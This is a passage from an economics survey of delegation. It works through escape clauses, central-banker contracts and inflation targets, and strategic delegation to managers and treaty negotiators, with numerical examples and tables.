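In the small model, whether the government keeps a promise can depend on what the public expects. Suppose there are no shocks, χ = k = 1, and the government has promised zero inflation under a rule that it can break at a cost of 1. If the public expects zero inflation, keeping the promise gives a loss of 1. Breaking it would bring inflation of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5 plus the cost of 1, a total of 1.5, so the government keeps the promise. Now suppose the public expects inflation of 1. Wages are then so high that keeping the promise would push output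 1 below normal, for a loss of 4. Breaking it would bring inflation of 1 and a loss of 2 plus the cost of 1, a total of 3, so the government breaks the promise.

Each belief comes true if people hold it, for any override cost between 0.5 and 2. In the bad case, the government incurs the override cost and society still gets the full inflation bias, so society would have been better off with no rule. An unbreakable rule would always give a loss of 1.

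Obstfeld worked through four examples with shocks and a government that could devalue at a fixed cost. For each, he calculated the best threshold for devaluing and the cost that would make the government choose it, then checked whether the same cost also allowed other outcomes. In the table, the degree of accommodation is the share of a shock that the government would offset if free to do so, which in the small model is 1/(1 + χ). Obstfeld measured losses by the percentage increase in the typical size of shocks that would cause the same loss for a government able to commit perfectly.

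| Temptation k | Degree of accommodation | Loss in the best outcome | Loss in other outcomes | Loss under a permanently fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 0.5 | 26 | none | 41 |
| 0.0075 | 0.9 | 137 | 150 | 216 |
| 0.015 | 0.9 | 190 | 265 | 216 |
| 0.015 | 0.75 | 87 | 240 and 329 | 100 |

The escape clause is better than a permanently fixed rate even in a bad outcome if the temptation is small, but its bad outcomes are worse than the fixed rate with the larger temptation. Obstfeld calls the last example "quite surprising" because it has an additional bad outcome even though its government is less inclined to accommodate than the one in the third example. In its worst outcome, the public expects prices to rise by 4.4 percent per period, compared with 4.5 percent with no commitment and 0.4 percent in the best outcome.

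The bad outcomes do damage even in years when the government doesn't devalue. Wages already allow for a devaluation, so if none happens, labour is too expensive and unemployment rises. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well. In 1989 its unemployment rate was 12.0 percent, against a European Community average of 9.6 percent, and its government paid 12.7 percent on three-month borrowing, while the comparable rates between banks were 9.3 percent in France and 7.1 percent in Germany. He added that Italy's large public debt gave investors another reason to doubt its promises, so the case is suggestive at best.

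A delegate like Lohmann's banker avoids the trap, at least in the small model, which is an advantage over a rule. Under a rule, inflation jumps when the government breaks it, from 0 to 1 in the example above, and this jump allows a higher expectation to come true. Lohmann's banker gives way gradually. If the public expects one more point of inflation, the banker delivers at most 1/(1 + χ) of a point more, which is half a point when χ = 1. A rise in expectations is therefore never fully met, and only one level of expected inflation comes true.

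But the advantage depends on the banker's knowing how far policy can depart from the government's wishes before the government overrules it. Geraats remarks that a banker who is uncertain about the government's preferences may actually be overruled. The banker might concede too little, and inflation would jump after all. The government's position also changes with elections. Lossani, Natale and Tirelli model two parties that put different weights on inflation, and the banker's freedom depends on which one wins. Wage setters who agree on pay before the vote have to allow for both outcomes.

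The right cost is also hard to set. Obstfeld shows that it has to fall on the policymaker personally, as a loss of political capital would, because a cost that also falls on society cannot by itself lead the policymaker to the best rule. Choosing its size would require detailed knowledge of the economy that nobody has. If the risk of a bad outcome is substantial, he thinks it might be best to make the cost of devaluation prohibitive and accept a rigid exchange rate. In the table of override costs, there is a different reason to err toward a high cost, which is that setting it too high did less harm than setting it too low when shocks were small.

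### Where the cost comes from

In the models, the cost of overruling the delegate, c, is just a number. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, asks why a government should face any such cost for overruling a central bank, when the politicians who created the bank by law can abolish it by law. Some commitments rest on physical obstacles, as when a general destroys a bridge so that the army cannot retreat, but no such obstacle protects a central bank. According to Lohmann, the government is deterred by an audience cost, a punishment by people who are watching. Voters may turn against the government, wage setters may write higher inflation into contracts, investors may move their money abroad, and other governments may stop cooperating on unrelated matters.

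The people who would punish a government for dismissing its central banker could also punish it for breaking a promise about inflation. Lohmann argues that they would defend the banker more reliably because creating an institution draws a line that everybody can see. A politician who has only made a promise can later say that people misunderstood it. That excuse is harder to use after dismissing a central banker for refusing an order, which will be front-page news. She compares the promise to a man asking a woman in a restaurant how she would feel about marrying him, and the institution to the same couple saying yes in church before their relatives. This is a better reply to McCallum than delay alone, because it shows that delegation moves the problem to a place where outsiders can more easily catch the government giving in.

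An ideal audience would punish a government that overruled the bank to win an election and forgive one that did so in an emergency, which Lohmann calls an excused defection. In terms of the 1992 model, the cost of overruling would then be high in ordinary years and close to zero when circumstances justified it. But the people who can punish a government heavily can seldom tell the two cases apart.

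Lohmann's example is France's decision to fix the franc to the German mark. After German unification, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, set interest rates to suit conditions in Germany, and France had to follow a policy that did not fit its own needs. A devaluation might have been justified, but French voters would have seen only that their government had failed in comparison with the Germans, and few would have listened to an explanation. The Bundesbank, by contrast, announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it without damage to its reputation. The unions, employers, banks and academic economists who followed the target understood the reasons for the misses, but such an audience is too small to decide an election.

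A government can't create the audience it wants, so Lohmann recommends combining several existing ones. One of the Bundesbank's audiences was the general public, which would punish a government that let inflation get out of control but paid no attention to the details of central bank law. Another was the governments of the German states, which cared little about inflation but guarded their right to appoint most of the bank's council, and which controlled the second house of parliament. Changing the bank's structure was therefore possible, but it meant a slow and politically damaging fight with the states.

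Lohmann adds the engineering principle of the *Sollbruchstelle*, a part of a machine that designers intend to break under stress so that the other parts are spared and the repair is cheap. The German central banking system changed greatly in 1957 and 1992, and some politicians suffered for it, but she finds no disruption to the economy. Countries also left the gold standard when they had to, and in her account that did extraordinary economic damage because the arrangement was too simple for one part to fail without the rest.

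The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any record of compliance. Lohmann applies it to the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments on condition that they reform and has had little success getting them to comply. She suggests that the poor record could mean that lenders are showing healthy flexibility by excusing justified lapses, or that no audience cares enough to punish anyone. These explanations are nearly opposite, and to choose between them, one would have to find out who was watching and what they could do before looking at how often governments broke their promises.

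Geraats describes how a central bank can be protected from being overruled even without an audience. In her model, the government sees how much money the bank creates but has only a rough idea of the disturbances the bank is responding to. A tight policy may mean that the bank is too strict, or it may be the right reaction to something the government can't see. Fear of overruling the bank by mistake can therefore hold the government back even when c is zero. Geraats thinks this is how the Federal Reserve kept Congress at a distance in the early 1980s, when its chairman, Paul Volcker, was bringing inflation down and drew what she calls a "monetary veil" over policy. She warns against demanding openness from central banks that do not yet have legal independence. But a delegate protected in this way is equally protected when its decisions are bad, because the principal can't judge them.

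If a central bank is protected mainly by audiences that notice interference, copying another country's law may achieve little. Governments that set up a central bank often imitate a successful one, and the designers of the European Central Bank drew on the Bundesbank. Lohmann doubts that the results carry over, because copying the statute does not reproduce the audience that the German public and states provided. She argues that well-run central banks are concentrated in rich, long-established democracies because these countries have many groups with different interests and information, some of whom will notice when a government interferes.

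## Whether a contract or a target does better than a biased person

Rogoff's banker does too little for output when a shock hits, and the power to overrule the banker only limits that damage. In the 1990s several economists argued that a government could avoid the damage altogether by appointing a banker with ordinary preferences and changing the terms of the job.

### A fine in proportion to inflation

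Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed tying the banker's rewards to the inflation that actually occurs. In the small model, suppose the banker has society's weights but loses t for every point of inflation. The banker then tries to keep (y − k)² + χπ² + tπ small, and sets

π = (πᵉ + k − t/2 − ε) / (1 + χ)

The fine enters this formula in the same place as the temptation k, with the opposite sign. Wage setters expect inflation of (k − t/2)/χ, so a fine of t = 2k brings expected inflation to zero. Inflation is then π = −ε/(1 + χ), the perfect rule that the government could not commit to. The fine has to be 2k to cancel the gain from surprise inflation, which reduces society's loss at a rate of 2k per point when output and inflation are both zero.

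The contract leaves the banker's response to shocks unchanged because the fine for one more point of inflation is the same whether inflation is at 0 or at 5. The fine lowers the inflation the banker chooses by the same amount every year, and wage setters allow for that in advance. A larger w instead adds a penalty that rises with each further point, so it restrains the banker most when a bad shock calls for the most inflation. The table uses χ = k = σ² = 1.

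| Arrangement | Inflation in a quiet year | Inflation after a shock of −2 | Output after that shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded banker, no fine | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 2.50 |
| Best cautious banker, w = 3.24 | 0.31 | 0.78 | −1.53 | 1.73 |
| Like-minded banker, fine of 2 per point | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.50 |

The government needs little information to run this scheme. Walsh showed that the scheme works even if only the central bank sees the shock, because the fine depends on inflation alone. The government also does not have to estimate how big shocks usually are, which it must do to choose the best w. When inflation falls below zero, the fine becomes a bonus, so on average the banker pays nothing.

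The penalty need not be a fine. In *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, Persson and Tabellini (2024) return to the contract approach they helped develop in 1993. They say the penalty could be a smaller chance of a bonus or reappointment, or the loss of reputation that follows public criticism.

### A lower target

The target-conservative banker of Svensson, who differs from society only in having a lower inflation target, needs no fine. If the target is k/χ below society's ideal rate, which the model sets at zero, the banker's inflation term is

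χ(π + k/χ)² = χπ² + 2kπ + k²/χ

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect any decision, and the middle term is Walsh's fine. The lower target therefore produces the same inflation and output as the contract in every year. With k = χ = 1 and an ideal rate of 2 percent, the government would set a target of 1 percent and inflation would average 2 percent. The bank would exceed its target in a typical year, and the public would expect this. Svensson accepted that such targets may be exceeded on average and lack full credibility, but thought they would be much easier to introduce than contracts.

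The two schemes are no longer equivalent when the banker's preferences are uncertain. Suppose that k = χ = 1 and that the new banker's w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. In a quiet year, either banker delivers zero inflation under a fine of 2 per point, because the fine cancels the temptation to inflate whatever the value of w. With a target of −1, the lenient banker delivers inflation of 0.33 and the strict one −0.33. The Bank of England working paper *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* also ranks the fine above the target, because a target makes inflation more variable under such uncertainty.

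Neither a contract nor a target corrects a banker who responds too much or too little to shocks. According to *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, the best contract is no longer a simple function of inflation once the bank's preferences differ from society's. A simple fine therefore works best with a banker who shares society's preferences, and the government still has to find such a person.

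### When the terms cannot keep up

The fine of 2k suits a temptation that is the same every year. *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood, 1997) studies what happens when the temptation varies because wage setters learn something about a supply shock before they sign wage contracts.

Suppose the shock in the small model has two parts, θ (theta), which wage setters know when they sign, and ε, which arrives later. If θ is −1, everybody knows that output will be a point lower than usual and that the banker will have a stronger wish to raise it, so wages allow for that wish. The inflation bias is now (k − θ − t/2)/w, and a fine of 2k reduces it to −θ/w. This is zero on average, but it is positive in bad years and negative in good ones. This variation does no good, because policy can't offset a shock that wages already reflect.

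A fine that varied with θ would solve the problem. But the government sets the terms before it knows θ, and Persson and Tabellini doubt that it could write θ into them anyway. The normal level of output is defined only within an economic model, and economists disagree about models.

A larger w shrinks −θ/w, so the cautious banker becomes useful again. The trade-off is the same as Rogoff's, with the variance of θ taking the place of k². If χ = k = 1, ε has variance 1 and θ has variance 0.25, the best banker has a w of about 1.89 and is also subject to the fine.

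| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Like-minded banker, no fine | 3.00 |
| Best cautious banker without a fine, w = 3.6 | 2.01 |
| Like-minded banker with a fine | 2.00 |
| Cautious banker with a fine, w = 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Perfect rule | 1.75 |

The fine offsets the steady part of the temptation, and the banker's own caution offsets part of the rest, so the government can choose a much less strict banker than it would need without the fine.

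Svensson found a similar result when a fall in output lasts into later years. The temptation to inflate then depends on last year's output, so a constant target or fine removes only the average bias. A target that the government adjusts each year removes the whole bias but leaves inflation too variable. Giving that target to a banker who puts extra weight on inflation corrects this.

The extra weight can come from a contract instead of the banker's character. Persson and Tabellini derive the best contract when the terms can't track the normal level of output, and it includes a penalty that grows with the square of the miss. This penalty affects the banker's decisions in the same way as raising w. They find that the penalty should be heavier when the normal level of output varies more, and lighter when the shocks the bank ought to soften are bigger.

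### Who would collect the fine?

The government also has to want to enforce the fine. Suppose it promises to charge 2 per point of inflation and the public believes it, so wages allow for none. The government is then tempted to waive the fine, just as it would be tempted to break a promise of zero inflation, because doing so cuts society's loss for the year from 1 to 0.5. Wage setters who foresee the waiver will expect inflation of 1, and the fine achieves nothing.

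McCallum's complaint that contracts only relocate the problem applies more strongly to a fine than to a strict banker. The government only has to leave a strict banker alone, but to impose a fine it must punish someone for doing what it wanted at the time. The audiences Lohmann describes would notice if the government dismissed a central banker, but might not notice if it failed to impose a penalty.

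Governments can also rewrite a target. In New Zealand, the finance minister and the governor of the central bank signed the first Policy Target Agreement in March 1990, with a target of 0 to 2 percent. Nobody could be appointed or reappointed governor without signing one. In Britain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer sends the Bank of England a public remit every year and can change the number each time. Persson and Tabellini report that the 2 percent target has never changed, despite long periods with interest rates near zero. They think the principal should set the target, because a bank has weaker incentives to meet one it chose for itself. But a principal who sets the target can also move it, so the protection again depends on how politically damaging a change would be.

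In practice, the penalty central bankers face is mostly embarrassment. Outside experts have reviewed the policy of Sweden's Riksbank four times for a committee of parliament, and publicized hearings follow the reviews. The Bank of England must explain itself in a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point. The letter is required only past that threshold, and for misses in either direction, so the penalty isn't proportional to inflation. A bank that dreads writing the letter will therefore respond too little to large shocks, as Rogoff's banker does. A bank that can use the letter to explain the shock has less to fear, but it can also use the letter to excuse a mistake.

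### Is there a temptation at all?

If k is zero, the right fine is zero, the right target is society's own, and the best banker is like-minded. Some economists think k is zero at modern central banks. Blinder, who had served on the Federal Reserve Board, wrote in *Monetary Policy Today* (2006) that he considered the debate over time inconsistency and inflation bias to be over, though he allowed that others might disagree. *The Science of Monetary Policy* (Clarida, Gali and Gertler, 1999) reports his argument that nobody on the Board wanted to push output above its normal level. It also reports a historical objection from Benjamin Friedman and Kenneth Kuttner, who pointed out that inflation fell in the main industrial countries without the institutional changes that the theory calls for. A possible answer is that several countries, including the United States, had in effect followed Rogoff's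 advice by appointing central bank heads who clearly disliked inflation.

Blinder's own paper gives a reason to be cautious about his conclusion. He asks why a central bank should regard very low unemployment as a loss, and doubts that Americans suffered when the rate fell to 3.9 percent. But he cites Alex Cukierman's point that the inflation bias returns if central bankers treat high unemployment as a loss but not low unemployment. A banker who can't measure the economy exactly and worries only about recessions will tend to err towards expansion, and wage setters will come to expect it. A central bank can therefore have an inflation bias even if nobody on its board wants output above normal.

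Romer and Romer (1997), in *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, accept that the temptation exists but think economists have overrated it and that ignorance has caused more of the damage. In the 1970s, policymakers acted on evidence that seemed to show a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Russia in 1992 and 1993, the central banker Viktor Gerashchenko believed that too little supply was causing inflation and that new credit for former state enterprises would reduce it. The result was massive inflation. A fine on inflation would not have stopped him, because he thought he was already reducing it.

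Romer and Romer would therefore choose central bankers for their expertise. They propose that a board of trustees with long terms appoint policymakers for short terms, so that politicians would have little influence and incompetent policymakers would not last. They still count lower inflation in economies more open to trade as evidence of the temptation to create surprise inflation, because surprise inflation does more harm there by weakening the currency.

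### Extra caution without any temptation

Clarida and colleagues found a case for a cautious banker even when k is zero. In their model, firms set prices based on expected inflation as well as present conditions, so inflation today depends on what firms think the bank will do later. When costs rise and the shock fades gradually, firms raise prices less immediately if they expect the bank to keep demand low until the shock has passed. A bank that decides afresh each period takes those expectations as given, so it restrains demand too little.

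Suppose each point of lost output directly lowers inflation by half a point, half of any shock carries over into the next period, and society gives inflation twice the weight of output. A shock arrives that would add one point to inflation. A bank that shares society's weights lets output fall by 1 and inflation rise by 1, for a loss of 0.5 × 1² + 1² = 1.5. If the bank could commit, each point of lost output would lower inflation by a whole point, half directly and half through expectations. It would then let output fall by 1.33 and hold inflation to 0.67, for a loss of 1.33.

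A bank that gave inflation four times the weight of output would make the same choices without commitment. In general, the bank's relative weight on output should be 1 − βρ times society's, where ρ is the share of the shock that carries over to the next period and β, a number just below 1, measures how much firms care about that period. If shocks don't carry over, ρ is zero and the bank has no reason to be more cautious than society.

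A constant fine or a lower target can't do this job. Average inflation is already where society wants it, so either one would push it too low and leave the response to shocks unchanged. The weight on inflation has to change, either through the person appointed or through a penalty that grows with the miss. Clarida and colleagues add that matching the best simple rule exactly would require knowing the true model of the economy, and that a bank able to commit to a more elaborate policy, one that also depended on past shocks, would do better still.

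### When interest rates cannot fall any further

*Conservatism and Liquidity Traps* (Nakata and Schmidt, 2014) finds that appointing a central banker who hates inflation can help an economy where interest rates sometimes fall to zero, even in a model that leaves out the usual temptation to create surprise inflation. This seems surprising because a central bank that has cut rates to zero in a slump can no longer raise demand in the usual way. It would like the public to expect more inflation, which would make borrowing cheaper in real terms.

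Their explanation is that firms in good times hold prices down because they know a slump may come, so inflation runs below target even when interest rates are above zero. A central banker who cares about output accepts part of this shortfall, because correcting it would push output above normal, while one who cares mainly about hitting the inflation target corrects more of it. People in a slump then expect higher inflation after the recovery, which reduces the damage while interest rates are stuck at zero. This works because the second banker dislikes inflation below target as much as inflation above it.

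Using a version of the model fitted to the American economy, Nakata and Schmidt calculated that the best such banker would reduce society's loss by 27 percent. A linear contract would reduce it by 39 percent, but it would have to reward inflation. When they assumed that prices and wages partly follow past inflation, both figures rose to 81 percent. Walsh's fine and Svensson's lower target are therefore risky at zero interest rates, because they would lower expected inflation when it needs to rise, while extra weight on a well-chosen target helps with either problem.

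Persson and Tabellini put both problems into one model. With interest rates at zero a quarter of the time and an ideal inflation rate of 2 percent, the best target for normal times is about 2.5 percent. The fine becomes a subsidy if the ordinary inflation bias is below about 0.6 of a percentage point. These are rough calculations from a very simple model, but they suggest that a government that misjudges the temptation to inflate can impose a fine when it should offer a subsidy, or the reverse.

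### Changing the person or the terms

These results are relevant to appointments outside central banking. Changing the delegate's terms works best when the temptation is steady and outsiders can measure the result, because the principal can then keep a like-minded delegate who responds properly to surprises. Inflation is unusually easy to measure. A dam inspector may go a whole career without a failure, so the inspector would almost never owe a fine for failures, and a fine large enough to matter might be more than the inspector could pay. It is easier to appoint an inspector who minds failures more than the dam's owner does.

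A cautious person is also the better choice if the principal would be reluctant to punish a lapse, or if the temptation changes in ways that no contract can cover. The principal then needs to know the candidate's character fairly well and be ready to leave the delegate alone when they disagree. If the principal can both choose the person and set enforceable terms, the example with θ suggests setting the terms first, since a delegate who works under them needs much less caution. If past mistakes came from ignorance, neither a stricter person nor a fine will prevent the next one, so the principal should look for someone who understands the subject better.

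## Delegates chosen to face rivals and negotiating partners

Wage setters respond to a central banker's reputation, but there are too many of them to bargain with. A principal often faces a single opponent, such as a competing firm or a foreign government, that adapts to the delegate it deals with. Strategic delegation means choosing a delegate whose preferences differ from the principal's in order to change how others behave. The best delegate may be more or less cautious than the principal, depending on how the opponent reacts.

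The idea goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would part with it for less than $16,000. Any price in between suits both, so each side concedes only if it thinks the other won't. A buyer who swears never to pay more than $16,000 is hard to believe. But if a company's directors authorize an agent to pay at most $16,000, and everybody knows the directors can't meet again for months, the seller has to take the offer or lose the sale. The agent gets the better price because he has no power to concede.

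Schelling also described a second kind of agent, whose own incentives differ from the principal's. Using such an agent is closer to appointing someone for their preferences. After a car accident, an insurance company's threat to sue is more convincing than a private citizen's, because the company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

Suppose two governments consider building a dam on a shared river. The dam is worth 10 to each and costs 12, so the total gain is 8. If they split the gain equally, each pays 6 and ends up 4 better off. Now suppose the first government sends a negotiator who worries more than it does about the farmland the dam would flood, and so values the dam at only 6. The negotiators see a total gain of 4 and split it equally, so the first government pays 4 and the second pays 8. Since the first government still values the dam at 10, it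 ends up 6 better off, and the second only 2.

The worry helps only if it is about the agreement itself. A negotiator who worried more about the floods the dam would prevent might value the dam at 14. That side would then pay 8, leaving its government only 2 better off. If both governments send negotiators who value the dam at 5.5, the valuations add up to less than the cost, so nobody builds it. Schelling also warned that each side may commit itself to a position the other can't accept.

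### Two firms and their managers

Rival firms usually don't negotiate, but each has to guess what the other will do. In the 1980s John Vickers asked what an owner should want from a manager when a competitor is watching. Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Steven Sklivas then took up the same question in 1987.

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each firm chooses its output without seeing the other's choice. If the rival produces r, a firm maximizes its profit by producing (1 − r)/2. Both firms do this when each produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3, and each earns 1/9.

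Now suppose one owner pays the manager a bonus of 1/4 for every unit sold, on top of a share of the profit, and the rival knows it. The profits given here leave out the bonus, because the owner can cut the manager's fixed salary by the same amount. The manager acts as though each unit sold for 1/4 more and produces 1/2. The rival's best reply is to cut its output to 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, but the owner earns 1/8, which is more than 1/9. The owner gains only because the rival cuts back. If the rival had kept producing 1/3, an output of 1/2 would have earned the owner only 1/12.

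The rival can hire an aggressive manager too. When each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both pay 1/5 per unit, each firm produces 2/5, and each owner earns 2/25, or 0.08. Both owners would be better off without the bonuses, but if only one dropped the bonus, that owner would earn about 0.071. Customers benefit because the price falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

A cautious manager, such as one who especially dislikes being left with unsold stock, has the opposite effect. If this manager produces 1/4, the rival expands to 3/8. The price rises, but the manager's firm earns 3/32, less than it would have earned without a delegate, while the rival earns 9/64.

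| Firm A's manager | Firm B's manager | Output of A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | Like-minded | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Aggressive | Like-minded | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/16 (0.063) |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/25 (0.080) | 2/25 (0.080) |
| Cautious | Like-minded | 1/4 and 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/32 (0.094) | 9/64 (0.141) |

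If both firms had managers who produced 1/4, each would earn 1/8, the most each can earn if they share profits equally. But either owner could then do better by switching to an aggressive manager. Owners could avoid this problem only with more elaborate contracts. Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai later showed that delegates can sustain any cooperative outcome if owners can write a broad enough range of contracts and everybody can see them.

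Fershtman and Judd found the same incentive in a more general model. When firms compete in quantities, the owner pays the manager more for an extra unit of output than that unit adds to profit. This distortion is smaller when costs are uncertain at the time the contract is signed, and larger when the two firms' costs tend to move together. Vickers took a different approach and similarly found that an owner would want to pay a manager for the firm's profit relative to its rivals', so that the manager benefits as much from a rival's loss as from the firm's own gain.

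### When rivals answer restraint with restraint

The result reverses when firms sell different but competing products and choose prices. Suppose each firm's sales are 1 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price, again with no costs. A firm's best price is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its rival's, so without delegation both charge 0.83 and earn 0.69.

If one owner hires a manager who fears a price war and behaves as though each unit cost 0.33 to make, that manager charges 1.03. The rival then has less need to keep its price low and raises it to 0.91. The first firm earns 0.72 and the rival 0.83. If the first firm had hired an aggressive manager who charged 0.70, the rival would have cut its price to 0.78 and the first firm would have earned only 0.65. If each owner hires the cautious manager who is best for its own firm, both firms charge about 1.14 and earn 0.88, at their customers' expense.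 Sklivas found that delegation makes firms behave more competitively when they compete in quantities and more like a cartel when they compete in prices.

In both examples, a firm gains when its rival holds back, but the rival's response to restraint differs. A firm that produces less leaves room for its rival to produce more, and economists call such choices strategic substitutes. A firm that charges more makes it safe for its rival to charge more, and these choices are called strategic complements. A principal gains from a cautious delegate when rivals answer restraint with restraint, and from a delegate bolder than itself when rivals take advantage of restraint. Rogoff's banker is an example of the first case, since wage setters who expect restraint ask for less.

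The rule can be hard to apply because real managers choose both prices and production, and a principal may not know in advance which of the two its rivals are mainly reacting to. An owner who misjudges this hires the wrong kind of manager. The cautious manager in the quantity example lowers the firm's profit by about 16 percent, and the aggressive manager in the price example lowers it by about 7 percent.

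### Voters and environmental treaties

In the political versions of this argument, the principal is usually the median voter, whose preferences decide an election, and the delegate is the politician who deals with other countries. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, studied two nations that each divide their resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. If a nation puts a share x of its resources into the public good, a citizen's wellbeing is the two nations' total provision of the public good plus θ ln(1 − x), where θ is the weight the citizen gives to the private good. A citizen acting alone would ignore the benefit to the other nation and choose x = 1 − θ, so both sides gain from negotiating.

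Segendorff compared two degrees of authority. Under weak delegation, the delegates only negotiate, and if the talks fail, the principals decide what their nations will do. Under strong delegation, the delegates make that decision too. The table gives the results when the two principals are identical, with θ = 0.2.

| Arrangement | θ of the delegates | Share each nation gives to the public good | Each principal's wellbeing |
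|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | none appointed | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.339 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

With either kind of delegation, the principals in this example choose delegates who care less about the public good than they do. The incentive is much greater under strong delegation, because a delegate with θ = 0.5 would contribute only half of the nation's resources if the talks broke down. This threat weakens the other side's bargaining position, so it agrees to contribute more. But both principals reason this way, and the resulting treaty is worse for both than no talks. Weak delegation can't do this much damage, since either principal could always negotiate in person. When Segendorf let principals choose the delegate's power as well, they still chose people with little interest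 in the public good and gave them full authority.

The result is bleaker in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005), where voters also back candidates less green than themselves. When pollution is global, the elected politicians ignore the environment altogether and their agreement achieves nothing. If governments can't negotiate and voters know this, the elected politicians may be greener, the damage smaller and the median voter better off. The dam example suggests why. Voters who expect talks want a negotiator who doesn't seem to need a deal, and a politician who cares about the climate obviously needs one.

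The incentive remains even without talks. *International externalities, strategic interaction, and domestic politics* (Siqueira, 2003) models two countries that each set their own tax on polluting consumption without negotiating. Voters still choose politicians less green than themselves, to leave more of the clean-up to the other country, and the outcome can be worse for the median voter than without delegation.

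How much harm this does depends on what the modeller assumes about costs. Arvaniti and Habla (2021), in *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, assumed that each further cut in emissions costs more than the last, which seems realistic for carbon. Governments in their model also appoint delegates who care less about climate damage, but negotiation still lowers total emissions compared with no cooperation. However, one of the governments may lose from the deal. When countries can sell emission permits to each other, governments have a further reason to appoint less concerned delegates, who can secure more permits to sell. Arvaniti and Habla calculate that carbon markets between any two of China, the European Union and the United States would leave one side worse off, whereas agreements on fixed limits without trading would benefit both.

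In some models voters choose greener delegates, and the rule about restraint explains at least part of the pattern. According to Arvaniti and Habla, Hattori found in 2010 that voters elect a less green politician when the countries' policies are strategic substitutes and a greener one when they are complements. They also describe a 2007 model by Roelfsema in which strict rules in one country drive production and its pollution to another. In that model, voters who care enough about the environment may elect someone greener than themselves. This is probably because a country that raises its pollution tax makes it less costly for its neighbour to do the same. The result disappears when pollution spreads evenly around the world, as carbon dioxide does.

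In Altamirano Cabrera's (2008) model of two unequal countries that can't make payments to each other, one elects a government greener than its median voter and the other elects one that is less green. Their treaty still leaves pollution lower than it would be without one.

The timing of the appointment can also reverse Segendorff's ranking of weak and strong delegation. Spycher and Winkler considered agreements that set only modest cuts for each member to attract more countries. If principals decide whether to join and then appoint delegates to set emissions, the choice of delegates undoes any benefit from the larger membership. If the delegates also decide whether to join, the principals can get the best outcome available to them. These models therefore don't seem to support a general recommendation about how much power to give a biased delegate.

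All of this is theory. Voters choose governments for many reasons, and presumably few are thinking about the next climate summit. They also have to live with the politician's other decisions, so choosing someone for their effect abroad can leave voters with policies they don't want at home.

### When the delegate has to join a majority

A tough negotiator can also be left out of the deal. This can't happen with two parties, since a deal needs both, but a legislature can reach one without some of its members. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad 2008) models districts that send delegates to decide on a public project and on who pays for it. A majority coalition forms first, and its members then bargain over the taxes.

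Inside the coalition, a district whose delegate values the project at one unit less pays one unit less in tax. This favours reluctant delegates, as Schelling would have expected. But whoever forms the coalition picks the delegates who value the project most, since they need the least compensation. An enthusiastic delegate is therefore more likely to be included, and the districts left outside pay the maximum tax.

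The voting rule determines which consideration is stronger. If a small majority can pass the project, a few winners share the taxes of many losers, so districts gain a lot from being in the majority and tend to choose enthusiasts. If the rule is close to unanimity, almost every district is in the majority and there are few losers to exploit, so districts choose delegates who are warier of the project than they are. A high maximum tax, which gives the minority little protection, shifts their choice back towards enthusiasts.

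In 1896 the economist Knut Wicksell argued for unanimity because a majority will otherwise approve projects at the minority's expense. Harstad's model supports this argument if the districts represent themselves. If they choose delegates strategically, unanimity blocks worthwhile projects, and the best rule requires a smaller majority.

Harstad offers the European Union as possible evidence. The ministers in its Council, which typically needs unanimity or a large majority, have a reputation for resisting change more than the Parliament and the Commission, which decide by simple majority. This fits the model, but national ministers might guard national powers under any voting rule. Harstad also notes that a minister makes decisions at home, where a bias harms the voters, so voters will want a minister who controls more domestic matters to have views closer to their own.

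### What the other side can see

So far the opponent has known what kind of delegate it was facing. Suppose instead that the rival in the quantity example can't see the manager's contract. If the rival produces only 1/4 because it believes the manager will get the bonus, the owner does best to cancel the bonus secretly. The manager then produces 3/8, and the firm earns 9/64 instead of 1/8. The rival can work this out, so it won't cut back to 1/4. The only stable outcome is the original one, in which each firm produces 1/3.

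Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, secret contracts can produce only outcomes that would also be equilibria without delegates. The conditions are that everyone knows a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems of managing an agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions usually fail. For example, an owner may pay a salesman by commission to make him work hard, and rivals who know salesmen need such pay will expect him to sell aggressively even if they never see his contract.

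Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another exception, which applies when one side moves first. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 and keeps $5, or $5 and keeps $1. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder playing in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. But the responder can hire a delegate whose pay depends on refusing $1 and accepting $5. If the proposer could see this contract, it would offer $5.

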